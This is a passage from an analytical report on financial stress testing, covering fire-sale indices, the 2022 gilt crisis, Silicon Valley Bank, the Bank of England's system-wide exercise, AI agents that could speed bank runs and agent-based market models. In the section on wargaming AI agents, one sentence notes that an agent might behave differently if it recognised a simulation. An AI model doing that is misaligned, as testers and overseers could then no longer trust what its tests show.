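Duarte and Eisenbach (2013) used Greenwood and colleagues' method to track fire-sale risk over time in *Fire-Sale Spillovers and Systemic Risk*. They applied the same hypothetical shock to the 100 largest American bank holding companies for each quarter from 1999 to 2016, with the banks' assets sorted into 17 classes. They then added up the losses from forced sales, excluding the direct losses from the shock, and divided the total by the banks' combined equity.

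The resulting index is the product of four factors:

- the size of the banks compared with the rest of the financial sector, which would have to buy what they sell
- the banks' leverage
- the speed at which they return to their target leverage
- the concentration of hard-to-sell assets in banks that are large, highly leveraged and quick to sell

The index, set to 100 in 1999, began to rise quickly in 2004, passed 200 by the end of 2006 and peaked at about 300 in the third quarter of 2008. It was back at 100 in 2011 and settled at around 40 from 2015. Duarte and Eisenbach compared it with 35 other measures of systemic risk. Only four rose steadily before the crisis, while 22 showed no sign of trouble until mid-2007 or later. Many measures rely on market prices, which tend to show little stress just before a crisis.

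Nobody could have used the index's early rise as a warning, because the paper first came out in October 2013. Duarte and Eisenbach limited the benefit of hindsight by estimating banks' behaviour in each quarter only from data up to that quarter. But they chose to study fire sales after a crisis in which fire sales had mattered, and they based their ratings of how hard each asset is to sell on rules written after 2008. Those ratings do not explain the early rise, because the index follows a similar path if every asset gets the same rating. But the data contain only one crisis, as Duarte and Eisenbach acknowledge.

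The method's ability to identify vulnerable banks is better supported, because it can be tested across many banks at once. Banks that were 1% more vulnerable to other banks' fire sales at the end of 2004 later received about 14–17% more capital from the US government's rescue programme in 2008 and 2009. With data from 2005 or 2006, this link was statistically significant only after adjusting for other features of the banks, and those adjusted comparisons covered just 40 banks. The method also identified home loans as the asset most able to spread losses and the one whose importance grew fastest before the crisis.

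The method is much worse at estimating the size of the losses. Published estimates of price impact differ by orders of magnitude, and Duarte and Eisenbach knew of none for bank loans, which make up a large share of banks' assets. This is why they report an index instead of a loss in dollars. The index also depends on the order in which banks sell their assets. It is about 90% lower on average if they sell their most liquid assets first than if they sell a bit of everything, and about 30% higher if they sell those assets last. In all three cases, it rises and falls over time in almost the same way. A regulator could therefore use the index to see whether the danger is growing, but not to decide how much money a rescue would need.

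Regulators can also use the index to compare policies. Without the government's capital, it would have been 59% higher at the end of 2008. If regulators had instead let banks reduce their leverage no faster than in 2006, it would have been 20% lower at its peak. Both results depend on the model's assumptions about how banks respond.

### Tests after 2008

A harder test of the index is whether it was useful in crises that came after its design. ABA Banking Journal's *N.Y. Fed* (2019) reported that in December 2019 the New York Fed's measures of banking vulnerability, including one for fire sales, were still well below their levels before the 2008 crisis. Three months later, the pandemic set off a worldwide rush for cash. Investment funds and foreign central banks sold so many US government bonds that the market stopped working properly, and the Federal Reserve had to buy huge amounts of bonds.

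The low reading was right about the banks, which did not need a rescue like that of 2008, though government support for the whole economy makes this weaker evidence for the index. The reading gave no warning about the bond market. The index covers banks, while much of the selling came from other investors. It also treats US government bonds as the easiest asset to sell, giving them a price impact of 1, compared with 15 for business loans. That is normally reasonable, but in March 2020 investors sold these bonds precisely because they expected to find buyers.

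The American bank failures of March 2023 showed how unrealised losses on securities can leave a bank open to a sudden loss of funding, as Crosignani, Eisenbach and Fringuellotti (2023) wrote in *Banking System Vulnerability*. The New York Fed revised the methodology behind its vulnerability measures that year, according to its blog, Liberty Street Economics. Only a later crisis can test whether the revised measures are better.

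Researchers have also begun to cover investors outside banking. *LRISK* (Jourde, Saillard and Van Dijk, 2026) estimates the pressure on prices if investors withdraw from many mutual funds at once. Its measure includes liquidity spirals, and it rises when withdrawals tend to hit many funds together and when the funds hold similar assets. This fills part of the gap that March 2020 exposed, but it still starts from an assumed wave of withdrawals. None of these models can predict when such a wave will come or what will set it off. The trigger was partly a trade report in 1987, probably mortgage losses in 2007, and a government budget in the UK gilt crisis of 2022.

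One input, how quickly traders sell, would be easier to measure for AI agents than for banks. Duarte and Eisenbach had to infer banks' selling speed from past balance sheets, using four years of them at a time. A tester with access to an AI trading agent could show it the same price fall hundreds of times and record how much it sells. A later simulation of AI wealth advisers does this on a small scale. To turn those sales into a feedback gain, the tester would still need to know how much money similar agents control and how many buyers would remain once those agents all started selling.

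## Two crises that stress tests did not foresee: UK gilts in 2022 and Silicon Valley Bank in 2023

By 2022 regulators understood fire sales and bank runs, and they had tests for parts of each. They were still unprepared for two crises less than six months apart, one among British pension funds and one at a Californian bank. They had misjudged how severe a shock to prepare for, which institutions to test and how quickly people would act.

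### Pension funds and the gilt market

Many British employers have promised their staff pensions of a fixed size. When interest rates fall, a pension scheme needs more money now to pay the same pension in 20 years. Long-term gilts protect against this because their prices rise when rates fall. But many schemes had too little money to cover their promises, so they also wanted shares and other investments with higher expected returns. *Risks from leverage* (Breeden, 2022) explains how liability-driven investment, or LDI, offered both. A scheme put some of its money into a fund that borrowed to buy extra gilts, so it could invest the rest of its money for growth.

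Suppose a scheme owes pensions worth £100 million today, all due in 20 years, and has £80 million. It puts £50 million into shares and £30 million into an LDI fund, which borrows £45 million and buys £75 million of gilts that pay out in 20 years. The interest rate on these gilts, known as the yield, then rises from 3.7% to 5%. The gilts and the pensions both lose about 22% of their value:

| £ million | Before | After |
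|---|---|---|
| Pensions owed | 100 | 78 |
| Shares | 50 | 50 |
| LDI fund's gilts | 75 | 58.5 |
| LDI fund's debt | 45 | 45 |
| Scheme's stake in the LDI fund | 30 | 13.5 |
| Scheme's deficit | 20 | 14.5 |

The scheme is better off, because its deficit has shrunk. But the fund's leverage has risen from 2.5 to 4.3, and its lenders want more collateral. To return to 2.5, the fund must either get about £10 million from the scheme or sell about £25 million of gilts. The scheme can easily raise £10 million by selling some shares, so whether the fund has to sell gilts depends on how quickly the scheme pays.

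In late September 2022, after the government announced its growth plan, 30-year gilt yields rose by 1.3 percentage points in a few days. As LDI funds used up their spare cash, the worst trouble came in pooled funds, which each managed money for many smaller pension schemes together. These funds made up only 10–15% of the LDI market. They typically gave schemes a week or two to pay in more money, which was too slow. Some schemes might also have chosen not to pay, because they could lose no more than they had already invested. Funds that served a single scheme made up the rest of the market. They could raise cash more easily, but some of them were selling gilts too.

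The Bank of England began buying gilts on 28 September, five days after the government's announcement, and bought £19.3 billion over 13 days. The purchases gave LDI funds time to reduce their leverage. During those days the funds raised over £40 billion and sold over £30 billion of gilts, according to Breeden. The £40 billion is good evidence that the pension schemes mostly had the money but could not deliver it within days.

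The Bank already knew about this danger. In 2018 it had run a stress simulation of LDI funds' leverage and access to cash, which led it to work more closely with the pensions and markets regulators. Many funds still entered September 2022 with too little spare cash for yields to rise 1.3 percentage points in a few days. Breeden called the move unprecedented, so a stress test based on the worst past move would have used too small a shock.

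The speed of the rise in yields mattered as much as its size. If yields had risen by the same amount over two months, schemes would have had time to top up their funds several times. A fund's spare cash has to cover the largest rise in yields that could occur before new money arrives, so getting schemes to pay in two days instead of two weeks could protect a fund in much the same way as a larger cash buffer.

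### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served technology companies and their investors. It tripled in size between 2019 and 2021, when interest rates were very low, and put most of the new deposits into long-term bonds. The duration of these bonds, which is roughly the percentage of their value they lose when interest rates rise by one percentage point, grew from 3.9 in late 2019 to 6.1 in late 2022 (Tahyar 2024, *Lessons from SVB's Sudden Failure*). By then, rates had risen sharply.

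At the end of 2022 the bank still looked healthy by its main capital ratio, which compares equity with assets weighted by their riskiness and stood at 12.1%. According to the Federal Reserve's April 2023 review of the failure, the ratio would have been 10.4% if the bank had been required to count its losses on bonds it classed as available for sale. That figure still excluded losses on bonds the bank planned to hold until they matured.

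On 8 March 2023 SVB announced that it had sold $21 billion of bonds at a loss and wanted to raise $2.25 billion of new capital. Customers withdrew over $40 billion the next day, and managers expected to lose over $100 billion more on 10 March. Together this was about 85% of the bank's deposits. Regulators closed it on 10 March. The Federal Reserve compared the run with two from 2008:

| Bank | Withdrawals | Time | Average per day |
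|---|---|---|---|
| Wachovia, 2008 | about $10 billion | 8 days | $1.3 billion |
| Washington Mutual, 2008 | $19 billion | 16 days | $1.2 billion |
| SVB, 2023 | over $40 billion | 1 day | over $40 billion |

SVB's customers left together because most of their deposits were above the limit for government insurance, many of them had the same investors, and the news spread on social media. A common measure of funding stability had rated these deposits as fairly safe because it did not account for their size, concentration or lack of insurance.

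### What the American tests covered

For years, the Fed's annual stress tests almost always featured a recession with lower inflation and plunging short-term interest rates, with exceptions in 2013 and 2015, according to CU Times' *Fed's Bank Tests Overlooked Risk of Rapid Rise in Interest Rates* (2023). SVB's bonds would probably have gained value in such a recession.

SVB was not in these tests anyway. Until 2018, the threshold for inclusion was $50 billion of assets. A law passed that year raised it, and the Fed's new rules gave growing banks a long time to adjust, so SVB would have faced its first test in 2024. Under the old rules, it would have been tested every year from 2020. The change also ended a requirement for SVB to run its own annual tests.

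Testing SVB earlier might not have helped much. The Virginia Bankers Association argued that the Fed's test, which focused on the wider economy, might have missed the bank's particular risks. The association has an interest in lighter regulation, but the Fed's choice of scenarios supports its argument. Passing a test that assumed falling interest rates could even have reassured people. The loss of the bank's own tests may have mattered more, because the old rules would have required SVB to include scenarios based on its own weaknesses.

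The rules on cash also assumed a much slower run. Large American banks must hold enough easily sold assets to cover 30 days of withdrawals under stress. SVB did not yet have to meet this rule. Fed staff later estimated that in February 2023 SVB would have passed the lighter version meant for banks like it but fallen about $14 billion short of the full version. The full rule would have exposed a weakness, but that shortfall was only about a third of what customers withdrew on 9 March.

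Like the pension schemes, SVB had practical trouble raising cash. In 2022 it did not test its ability to borrow from the Fed's emergency lending facility, and it had not arranged the right collateral. The Fed doubted that better preparation would have saved the bank, though it could have made the failure more orderly.

SVB's own tests of whether it had enough cash did give a warning, as the bank failed them repeatedly from July 2022. Managers planned to arrange more funding but had not finished by March 2023, and they also switched to less conservative assumptions, which hid part of the problem. In April 2022, when the bank exceeded its limit on interest-rate risk, they had likewise changed an assumption about its deposits instead of reducing the risk.

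Supervisors knew about much of this too. The bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. According to the Federal Reserve's account, a meeting with its Board on 14 February 2023, less than a month before the run, covered the effects of rising rates and referred specifically to SVB. The Fed inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) concluded that examiners should have looked closely at the risks from rising rates. Better scenarios would not have fixed this part of the failure, because neither the managers nor the supervisors acted quickly on what they already knew.

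### Is it fair to blame a test for missing a crisis?

Defenders of stress tests point out that a test measures whether an institution could survive a chosen shock and does not forecast which shock will come. The Federal Reserve's *2024 Stress Test Scenarios* (2024) describes its recessions as hypothetical. On this view, nobody should criticise the Bank of England's 2018 simulation for failing to predict a government announcement in 2022.

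That is a good answer to complaints about timing and triggers, but it does not justify the choice of scenarios in the US. By early 2023 interest rates had been rising for about a year, so testers could have asked how this had affected banks without forecasting anything. The Fed also uses its stress test results to set capital requirements, so the test gives banks no reason to hold capital against a risk that never appears in a scenario.

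The defence also does not cover assumptions about behaviour. Even when the shock is hypothetical, a tester can be right or wrong about how long a pension scheme needs to send money. A tester can also be right or wrong about how fast depositors can withdraw their money, although that is much harder to measure before a run.

Testers can rely less on a single scenario by using reverse stress testing, which starts with a failure and works backwards to what would cause it. The LDI fund in the example would lose all its equity if yields rose by about 2.7 percentage points. Its managers can calculate this without knowing how likely such a rise is, and then decide whether they are comfortable with the risk.

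Someone must still decide how much protection is enough. According to the pensions magazine IPE, Breeden later said that LDI funds should be able to survive "severe but plausible" shocks without selling gilts, but could not insure themselves against every possible shock. Before September 2022, probably few people would have considered a rise of 1.3 points in a few days plausible.

### AI agents that move deposits

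SVB's customers emptied their accounts without help from AI agents. In a November 2026 speech, *Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence*, Barr (2026) warned that agents could make runs even faster. He argued that they could spot a better interest rate or a sign of trouble at a bank and move money without waiting for the customer. This could lead to runs that "unfold in minutes", according to Charles (2026), in *Fed Governor Warns That AI Can Access Your Bank Account Without Permission*.

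A stress test would need a separate scenario for each of these two triggers, because their effects would differ. An agent that looks for better interest rates could move money even when every bank is sound, which would make deposits a less stable source of funding. An agent that watches for signs of trouble would matter mainly in a crisis, and mainly for uninsured deposits, because customers with insured deposits have much less to fear.

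Others think such runs are unlikely soon because technical hurdles and customers' inertia stand in the way (Crosman, 2026, *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say*). Inertia is a good reason to expect slow adoption, since customers must choose an agent and give it access to their accounts. It offers less protection once they have done so, because an agent with standing instructions can act while its owner does nothing.

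Agents could also take away the time that regulators have relied on to respond to a run. At SVB, a night passed between the first wave of withdrawals and the bank's closure. If a run lasted only minutes, officials might not have time to meet, let alone arrange a rescue.

The size of the danger depends on how much money agents control, which banks may struggle to find out. According to Barr, major banks have already encountered agents whose authority to act in customers' accounts they could not verify. He wanted strict authentication, proof of consent for specific actions and technical limits on what agents can do. Such limits, for example delays on very large transfers, could slow a run as well as prevent fraud.

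### A theory of faster crises

Danielsson and Uthemann (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, use game theory to argue that AI will make crises faster and more severe. In their model, each trader chooses whether to run (sell or withdraw money) or stay. Running pays nothing, while staying costs *c* and earns *b* if there is no crisis. A crisis occurs if the share of traders who run exceeds θ, the largest share the system can withstand.

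Each trader has slightly different information about θ. A trader who is undecided between running and staying thinks any share of the others, from 0% to 100%, is equally likely to run. To this trader, the chance that the system survives is θ, so staying is worth *b*θ − *c* on average, which is zero when θ = *c*/*b*. If *b* is 10 and *c* is 4, traders run and cause a crisis whenever the system cannot withstand the loss of 40% of them.

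One of Danielsson and Uthemann's three assumptions about AI is that it judges the state of the system more accurately than people do. This leaves the 40% threshold unchanged but makes behaviour more uniform, with almost everybody running when the system's strength is below the threshold and almost nobody otherwise. A small decline in strength can then turn calm into a full run.

They also assume that AI systems rely on similar data and models. When traders give enough weight to information they all share, the same conditions can lead everyone to stay or everyone to run, depending on what they expect others to do. A false report could then be enough to start a crisis.

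The remaining assumption is that AI agents are better at getting out. Humans who try to run succeed with probability *p*, while AI agents always succeed. If AI agents make up a share μ of traders, the threshold becomes:

θ* = (*c*/*b*) × [(1 − μ)*p* + μ]

Slow humans protect the system in this model, because a failed attempt to withdraw money leaves the money where it is. If *c*/*b* is 0.4 and humans succeed half the time, the threshold rises with the share of AI agents:

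| Share of AI agents | A crisis occurs if the system cannot withstand the loss of |
|---|---|
| 0% | 20% of traders |
| 50% | 30% of traders |
| 100% | 40% of traders |

The assumption about accuracy conflicts with the paper's argument elsewhere that AI will be least reliable in a crisis because each crisis differs from the ones in its training data. The assumption about similarity is more convincing. Quant funds with similar methods had already made similar trades in August 2007, and researchers can test the assumption directly by giving different AI systems the same news, as later experiments with simulated depositors do.

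The weakest assumption is that AI agents always exit in time, and the argument about speed depends on it. When most traders are AI agents, they cannot all exit first. SVB closed before customers could withdraw the $100 billion that its managers expected to lose on its last day. If crowding made AI agents no more likely than humans to exit in time, the threshold in the table would stay at 20% whatever the share of AI agents.

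The model also leaves out the passage of time. All traders choose once, at the same time, and speed appears only as a better chance of escape. The formula can therefore show that AI makes a crisis more likely, but not that a crisis would last minutes instead of days. Danielsson and Uthemann support the claim about minutes separately, partly by pointing to earlier crashes in automated markets. The claim is plausible, but a model of it would need to include how quickly agents act, payments go through and a central bank can respond.

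They propose that central banks commit in advance to emergency support that starts automatically, for example when prices fall by a set amount. Traders who know that prices cannot fall much further have less reason to rush to sell. The Bank of England took five days to step in after the growth plan, which would be far too slow for a crisis that lasted minutes. But a guaranteed rescue might encourage funds to borrow more and keep less spare cash, which was how the LDI funds got into trouble.

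Danielsson and Uthemann also propose replacing some assumptions about behaviour with measurements. A regulator's AI system would ask firms' AI systems how they would respond to a shock, add up their answers, and then ask how they would respond to the combined effect. They see this as a faster version of an exercise the Bank of England has already carried out with financial firms.

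## The Bank of England's system-wide exercise

The exercise that Danielsson and Uthemann hope to speed up took 17 months. The Bank of England launched its "system-wide exploratory scenario" in June 2023, and its final report, Bank of England (2024), describes the exercise as the first of its kind in the world. About 50 banks, insurers, pension schemes, hedge funds, asset managers and clearing houses took part. A clearing house stands between the buyer and seller in a trade, so that neither suffers if the other defaults, and collects margin from both. The participants accounted for over 60% of gilt trading in 2023 and over 90% of the leveraged LDI market, where the 2022 gilt crisis began.

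### The shock and the two rounds

In the scenario, geopolitical tensions disrupt markets for ten working days. Gilt yields rise by 1.15 percentage points, slightly less than in 2022. The gap between the yields on sterling corporate bonds and gilts widens by 1.3 percentage points, about as much as in March 2020. A medium-sized hedge fund defaults, which makes banks nervous about their other clients.

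*System-wide stress testing* (2026), a report to the G7 by the Banque de France and the Bank of England, explains how the Bank chose the severity of its shock. The shock had to force most firms to act, but no single price could move more than it had in some earlier ten-day period. That limit would have produced too mild a shock before the 2022 gilt crisis. The 2023 scenario went beyond past crises mainly by combining two of them.

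The first round began in November 2023 and the second came after June 2024, according to the Bank of England's *System-wide exploratory scenario* page. In the first round, the Bank gave firms daily values for about 40 market variables and a description of what was happening. Funds, insurers and pension schemes worked out their losses day by day and reported what they would do and why. Banks reported how many bonds they would buy from clients and, for each client in the exercise, whether they would renew its repo loans or lend it more. Bank of England staff then added the answers together, scaled the totals up to allow for firms outside the exercise, and looked for plans that conflicted.

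In the second round, the Bank told firms what it had found and made the scenario worse to reflect their combined actions. Corporate bond prices fell further, and repo and hedging derivatives became harder to get. Firms then said whether they would change their plans.

### Gilts and corporate bonds

Non-banks faced about £94 billion of margin calls, most of them to cover losses that had already happened. They met most of these calls by handing over gilts and other securities they already owned. LDI funds had much larger buffers than in 2022, because regulators now expect them to withstand a rise in yields of about 2.5 percentage points. Partly for this reason, non-banks sold only £4.7 billion of gilts in the exercise, compared with the roughly £38 billion that LDI and pension funds sold in the first three weeks of the 2022 crisis.

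The gilt market passed by a narrow margin. Banks and hedge funds bought almost all of the £4.7 billion, but these sales used up 70% of what the banks' market makers were willing to hold before demanding better terms. Another £0.5 billion of long-dated gilts would have used up the rest.

The smaller corporate bond market did worse than the gilt market, partly because LDI funds wanted to quickly refill the buffers that had protected gilts. After meeting their margin calls, the funds asked pension schemes for £16.5 billion. Many schemes had standing instructions to sell particular assets, often corporate bonds, whatever the price. Insurers and banks also wanted to sell corporate bonds, but market makers were willing to hold only about £4 billion of them, and five banks accounted for 85% of that. About £3 billion of sell orders went unfilled.

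Lower prices in the second round attracted some insurers and pension schemes as buyers, but about £2 billion of orders still went unfilled. Prices would have had to fall further to fill them. The exercise cannot show how far because the Bank stopped after two rounds.

Even so, the Bank found no self-reinforcing spiral. Sell orders fell by about £0.2 billion when the Bank lowered the price, so the feedback gain in this market was low, at least for price falls of this size. The trouble came from a shortage of buyers, because investors who might have wanted cheap bonds needed weeks or months to study the companies and find the money.

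Some of the results were out of date when the Bank published them. Firms had based their answers on their holdings on 31 October 2023, when hedge funds were net lenders of cash in the gilt repo market. By November 2024 they were net borrowers of about £50 billion. The Bank estimated that a similar shock in October 2024, together with a 10% cut in banks' repo lending to hedge funds, could lead to up to £5 billion of extra gilt sales. That would more than double total gilt sales and exhaust market makers' capacity to buy them. The warning proved fairly accurate when hedge funds retreated from gilts in early 2026.

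### Plans that did not fit together

The main finding was that firms overestimated both the extra margin that clearing houses would demand and the new repo funding that banks would provide.

Clearing houses collect initial margin as a deposit against losses they might suffer if a member defaults. The median increase projected by the firms that deal directly with clearing houses was nine times as high as the clearing houses' own projection. Firms expected margin to jump as it had in past crises, such as early 2020, when it rose by 40% worldwide. But clearing houses calculate initial margin from past price movements, and their data already included the crises of 2020 and 2022, so the scenario raised it by less than 5%. Overestimating margin is fairly safe, but after a long calm period, the same reliance on recent experience could lead firms to underestimate it.

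Overestimating a source of cash is more dangerous. More than half of the fund managers saw additional repo as a way to meet urgent needs, but over a third of those managers had at least one fund that every bank in the exercise would have refused. The banks had enough money to lend but refused because they worried about their clients' ability to repay.

Many banks also tightened the terms of existing loans, often doubling the margin on repo loans, known as the haircut. This could have started a margin spiral, but the funds had enough spare cash and securities to cover the increase. They could also cope without much new repo, since they asked for relatively little. Some might have had to sell gilts if their buffers had been smaller.

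Supervisors could have found the conflict over repo only by comparing different firms' plans. Suppose a fund plans to borrow £50 million from its bank in a crisis, while the bank plans to lend nothing extra. If supervisors test the two firms separately, they accept the fund's plan because the bank has lent to it for years, and the bank's plan because the bank is a careful lender. Both firms pass, although the fund will not get its money.

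A supervisor could instead tell every fund to assume that it will get no new repo. This would be prudent but still a guess, and in the exercise a few banks were willing to lend enough to meet most of the requests. It would also lead funds to plan asset sales, so many firms would again be relying on the same buyers.

In a 2024 test by EIOPA, the EU's insurance regulator, every insurer could raise the cash it needed, but their combined plans implied €306 billion of net asset sales in a single quarter, according to ACPR, AMF and Banque de France's *System-Wide Stress Test Interim Report* (2026). This was about 4% of bond trading in the European Economic Area, so the sales may have been possible. But they were concentrated in government bonds and listed shares, and the test did not let insurers revise their plans in response to what others were selling.

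### Models, firms' answers, or both

A tester can get the reactions from a model, from the firms themselves or from a mixture of the two:

| Design | Source of the reactions | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Top-down | Rules in the authority's own model | European Central Bank's ISA model, Bank of Canada's STRESS model |
| Bottom-up | Firms' answers | UK exercise of 2023–24 |
| Hybrid | Firms' answers combined with a model | French exercise, European Central Bank's MaSTER exercise |

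Top-down tests are the quickest, because an authority can run them with data it already has as soon as markets are unsettled. The ISA model traces cash shortages between individual banks, investment funds and insurers, and the central banks of Germany, Italy and France have built on it. The Bank of Canada has modelled how a climate shock would spread through banks, insurers, investment funds and pension funds. It is now developing STRESS to follow how institutions adjust their balance sheets in a wider range of scenarios.

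These models have to assume how firms behave, and a rule based on average behaviour can miss the one firm that sells early or refuses to lend. Banque de France and the Bank of England point out that many of the models also calculate price falls with a formula that does not specify who buys. In the UK exercise, the identity of the buyers was the most important factor for corporate bonds. A standard formula would have given a lower price for the bonds without showing that most potential buyers would stay away for weeks.

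Hybrid designs try to get around this. MaSTER used a model to calculate how institutions would react to the results of a bottom-up stress test. The Bank of England has used firms' answers from its exercise to build models of six kinds of institution. These models estimate the orders individual firms would place for gilts and corporate bonds, so the Bank can update its findings without questioning 50 firms again. But if the firms were wrong about how they would behave, the models will contain the same errors.

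The French exercise covers banks, insurers and asset managers. In its scenario, European share prices fall by 31% in three days and then recover slightly, ending 25% down after ten working days. Firms have to respond each day as if they did not know what would come next, and they may not assume extraordinary public support. The French authorities give no explanation for the shock because they want to see how firms' existing risk rules would work without a debate about causes. The UK exercise did explain its shock, and the hedge fund default in its scenario caused much of the banks' caution about repo.

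The French authorities look for conflicting plans by comparing what the two sides of each relationship report. If a bank reports a €500 million exposure to an insurer, they check whether the insurer reports something similar. They also look for herding by testing whether firms' actions are more alike than they should be. The interim report describes the method but gives no results. The second round was due in June and July 2026, and the final report in the last quarter of that year.

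### What it costs to ask firms

The French exercise is voluntary and leaves out offshore hedge funds, pension funds, foreign clearing houses and most foreign institutions, any of which could be large sellers in a crisis. The authorities use models to estimate how these institutions would react, which brings back the guesswork that asking firms was meant to avoid. The Bank of England also had to estimate the reactions of pension schemes outside its exercise, using regulatory data and conversations with the industry.

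Collecting the answers is slow. French firms were supposed to submit theirs by the end of October 2025, but some arrived only in early 2026, and the authorities then had to check and clean the data. The exercise uses firms' positions on 31 March 2025, so the second round tested portfolios more than a year old.

Firms may also act differently in a real crisis. Authorities in both countries promised not to use the answers against individual firms, which encourages honesty. But Banque de France and the Bank of England warn that firms may check voluntary answers less carefully than mandatory ones. The Bank of England also says banks might buy fewer bonds in a real crisis than they said they would, in which case the £3 billion of unfilled orders was an underestimate.

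After the UK exercise, participating firms reconsidered their assumptions about one another and brought together departments that would have to cooperate in a crisis. An exercise that prepares firms in this way is closer to what the Treasury Committee wanted from AI stress tests than a simulation run entirely inside a central bank.

### Putting AI agents through the rounds

The Bank of England's current exercise on private markets is due to finish in 2027. Its scenario is a deep global recession in which AI investments lose value and AI development slows, according to Claims Journal. This treats AI as something investors own. As of October 2026, the Bank had not decided whether to make AI the subject of its next exercise. If it does, it could treat AI agents as participants instead.

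At its June meeting, the AI Consortium, a group of mostly industry experts convened by the Bank and the FCA, discussed how AI could speed up contagion. According to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), members warned against trying to forecast specific outcomes and preferred wargaming, which uses simulations to explore how a system could fail. They noted that an outage at a shared supplier might spread within minutes, while similar errors at many firms might build up slowly and become visible only when someone compared the firms. These are the members' views, not official policy.

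Their preference makes sense, because there is little history for estimating how likely a crisis among AI agents is. But a wargame, like a reverse stress test, can reveal one way the system could fail without showing how likely that failure is.

The UK and French exercises suggest how such a wargame might work, though the design described here is an inference from them and not an existing plan. Each company would run its own agents on a common scenario, with simulated accounts and tools in place of real ones. It would report what the agents did but could keep the agents themselves private. A coordinator would combine the actions, calculate the resulting prices, delays and refusals, and send these back to the companies as conditions for the agents' next round. The rounds would continue until the agents' behaviour settled or the coordinator concluded that it would not.

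The same design could work outside finance. Suppose five companies' agents all use an online service that can handle 10,000 requests a minute and normally receives 7,500. A rival service fails, and each company's agents send this one an extra 1,000 requests a minute. Testing any one company alone would reveal no problem, because the service has room for 2,500 more. But the five companies together add 5,000, which brings the total to 12,500, and 2,500 requests fail each minute.

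In the second round, the agents learn about the failures. If they retry every failed request while sending new ones at the same rate, the service receives 15,000 requests in the next minute and 17,500 the minute after. If they put off less urgent work, the overload can end. The second round is needed because the first shows only that the companies' backup plans conflict, not whether the agents' reactions will make the overload worse.

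Unlike traders, agents can repeat the same scenario a thousand times. The French authorities expect firms' reactions to change out of proportion to the size of the shock, but they cannot keep asking people to repeat the exercise at different severities. With agents, a tester could try 20 severities and look for the point where behaviour suddenly changes. The tester could also estimate the feedback gain by comparing the losses in successive rounds. The tester would observe actions instead of stated intentions, although an agent that recognised the simulation might behave differently in it.

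The scenario would need a story as well as prices. A simple trading program may read only prices, but an agent built on a language model can also react to news and messages. A scenario without a story, like the one in the French exercise, would therefore omit much of what might make such agents herd. The tester would probably need to run several versions of the story to find out whether the wording alone changed the result.

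Repeated runs would not make up for missing participants. If a foreign fund refused to take part, a thousand runs of one bank's agent could not show how the fund's agent would behave. To scale up the results, the coordinator would still need a count of similar agents.

The results might also go out of date quickly. Hedge funds took about a year to change their positions enough to undermine the Bank's finding on gilts. An agent's owner could give it new instructions or a different foundation model the week after the test, perhaps because of what the test had revealed. Companies would need to rerun the scenario after each important change, which would be practical only if they kept the simulated accounts and tools ready. Their staff would also have to take part, because staff might switch the agents off in a real crisis.

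## What agent-based models of markets have predicted

Asking firms what they would do in a crisis, as the Bank of England did, is slow. An agent-based model replaces the firms' answers with written rules, so a modeller can simulate the crisis as often as needed. This helps only if the rules resemble real behaviour, and a few forecasts from such models can be used to check whether they do.

### Building a market from rules

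The simulated actors in a market model respond to each new price, their responses change the price again, and the computer repeats these steps many times. Calibrating the model means using real data to set the numbers in the actors' rules.

Choi and Choi (2026), in *Agent-Based modeling in financial markets*, describe a classic design with two types of trader. Value investors buy when the price is below what they think a share is worth and sell when it is above. Trend followers buy after the price rises and sell after it falls.

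Suppose a share is worth £100 and the market has 100 traders, each either a value investor or a trend follower. Each value investor's orders move the price 1p towards £100 for every £1 it is away from £100. Each trend follower's orders move the price 2p in the direction of its last move for every £1 of that move. A false rumour knocks the price from £100 to £95. With 30 trend followers, the 70 value investors push the price up by £3.50 in the next step and the trend followers push it down by £3, so the price rises to £95.50. With 60 trend followers, it falls to £91.

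| Steps after the rumour | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price with 30 trend followers (£) | 95.0 | 95.5 | 99.0 | 101.8 | 102.2 | 100.9 | 99.5 | 99.0 |
| Price with 60 trend followers (£) | 95.0 | 91.0 | 89.8 | 92.4 | 98.6 | 106.6 | 113.5 | 116.4 |

The tipping point is 50 trend followers. With fewer, the swings fade, and with more, they grow.

Traders can also change type. In a rule by the economists Brock and Hommes, they tend to switch to the strategy that has recently earned more:

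share of trend followers = e^(βT) / (e^(βT) + e^(βV))

Here T and V are the recent profits of trend followers and value investors in pounds, and β measures how strongly traders respond to the difference. If trend followers have earned 40p more than value investors, they make up 60% of the market when β is 1 and 88% when β is 5. A run of price moves that happens to reward trend followers can therefore make a calm market unstable, even though the share is still worth £100.

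If the market spends half its time with 30 trend followers and half with 60, the average is 45, which is below the tipping point. An equation for the average trader would therefore predict that every disturbance fades, but in this market disturbances grow if they arrive when there are 60 trend followers.

### Nasdaq's move to decimals

In the late 1990s, the smallest possible change in an American share price, called the tick, was a sixteenth of a dollar, or 6.25 cents, and regulators were considering cutting it to one cent. *An Agent-based Model of the Nasdaq Stock Market* (Outkin, 2012) describes a simulation that the company BiosGroup built to work out the effects. When the project started, the team did not know whether or when the change would happen.

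The simulation covered a single stock whose true value moved at random. Investors received imprecise information about this value, and some gave more weight to price trends. Some market makers set prices by fixed rules, while others learned by trial and error. When an actor went bankrupt, a new one with a different strategy could replace it.

Nasdaq gave the team records showing which market maker had made each trade, data that outsiders can rarely get. The team used the records to reconstruct individual strategies, and the simulation matched real behaviour with a precision of 60–70% for some fairly simple ones.

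The team was particularly interested in "parasitic" traders, who step in front of someone else's order by offering a slightly better price. On an order for 1,000 shares, this costs $62.50 with a tick of a sixteenth of a dollar but only $10 with a one-cent tick. Stepping ahead should therefore become more common when the tick shrinks.

Nasdaq switched to decimals in March and April 2001. It soon reported the early results to regulators, and PLANSPONSOR's *NASDAQ Reports Smooth Sailing with Decimal Switch* (2001) gives some of the figures. *Securities Markets* (2005), by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), covers a longer period. The table compares the team's six main predictions with this evidence and with Outkin's own assessment.

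| Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Parasitic strategies may work better | Large investors displayed fewer orders because others could step ahead of them for a penny |
| Trading volume will rise, by anything from 15% to 600% | Up 1% by June 2001 |
| Prices will reflect true value less well | Unclear, because nobody can observe true value |
| The effect on investors' wealth may be ambiguous | Of 23 large investors, 15 reported lower trading costs, 5 no change and 3 higher costs |
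| Market makers will abruptly change strategies | Clear support, according to Outkin |
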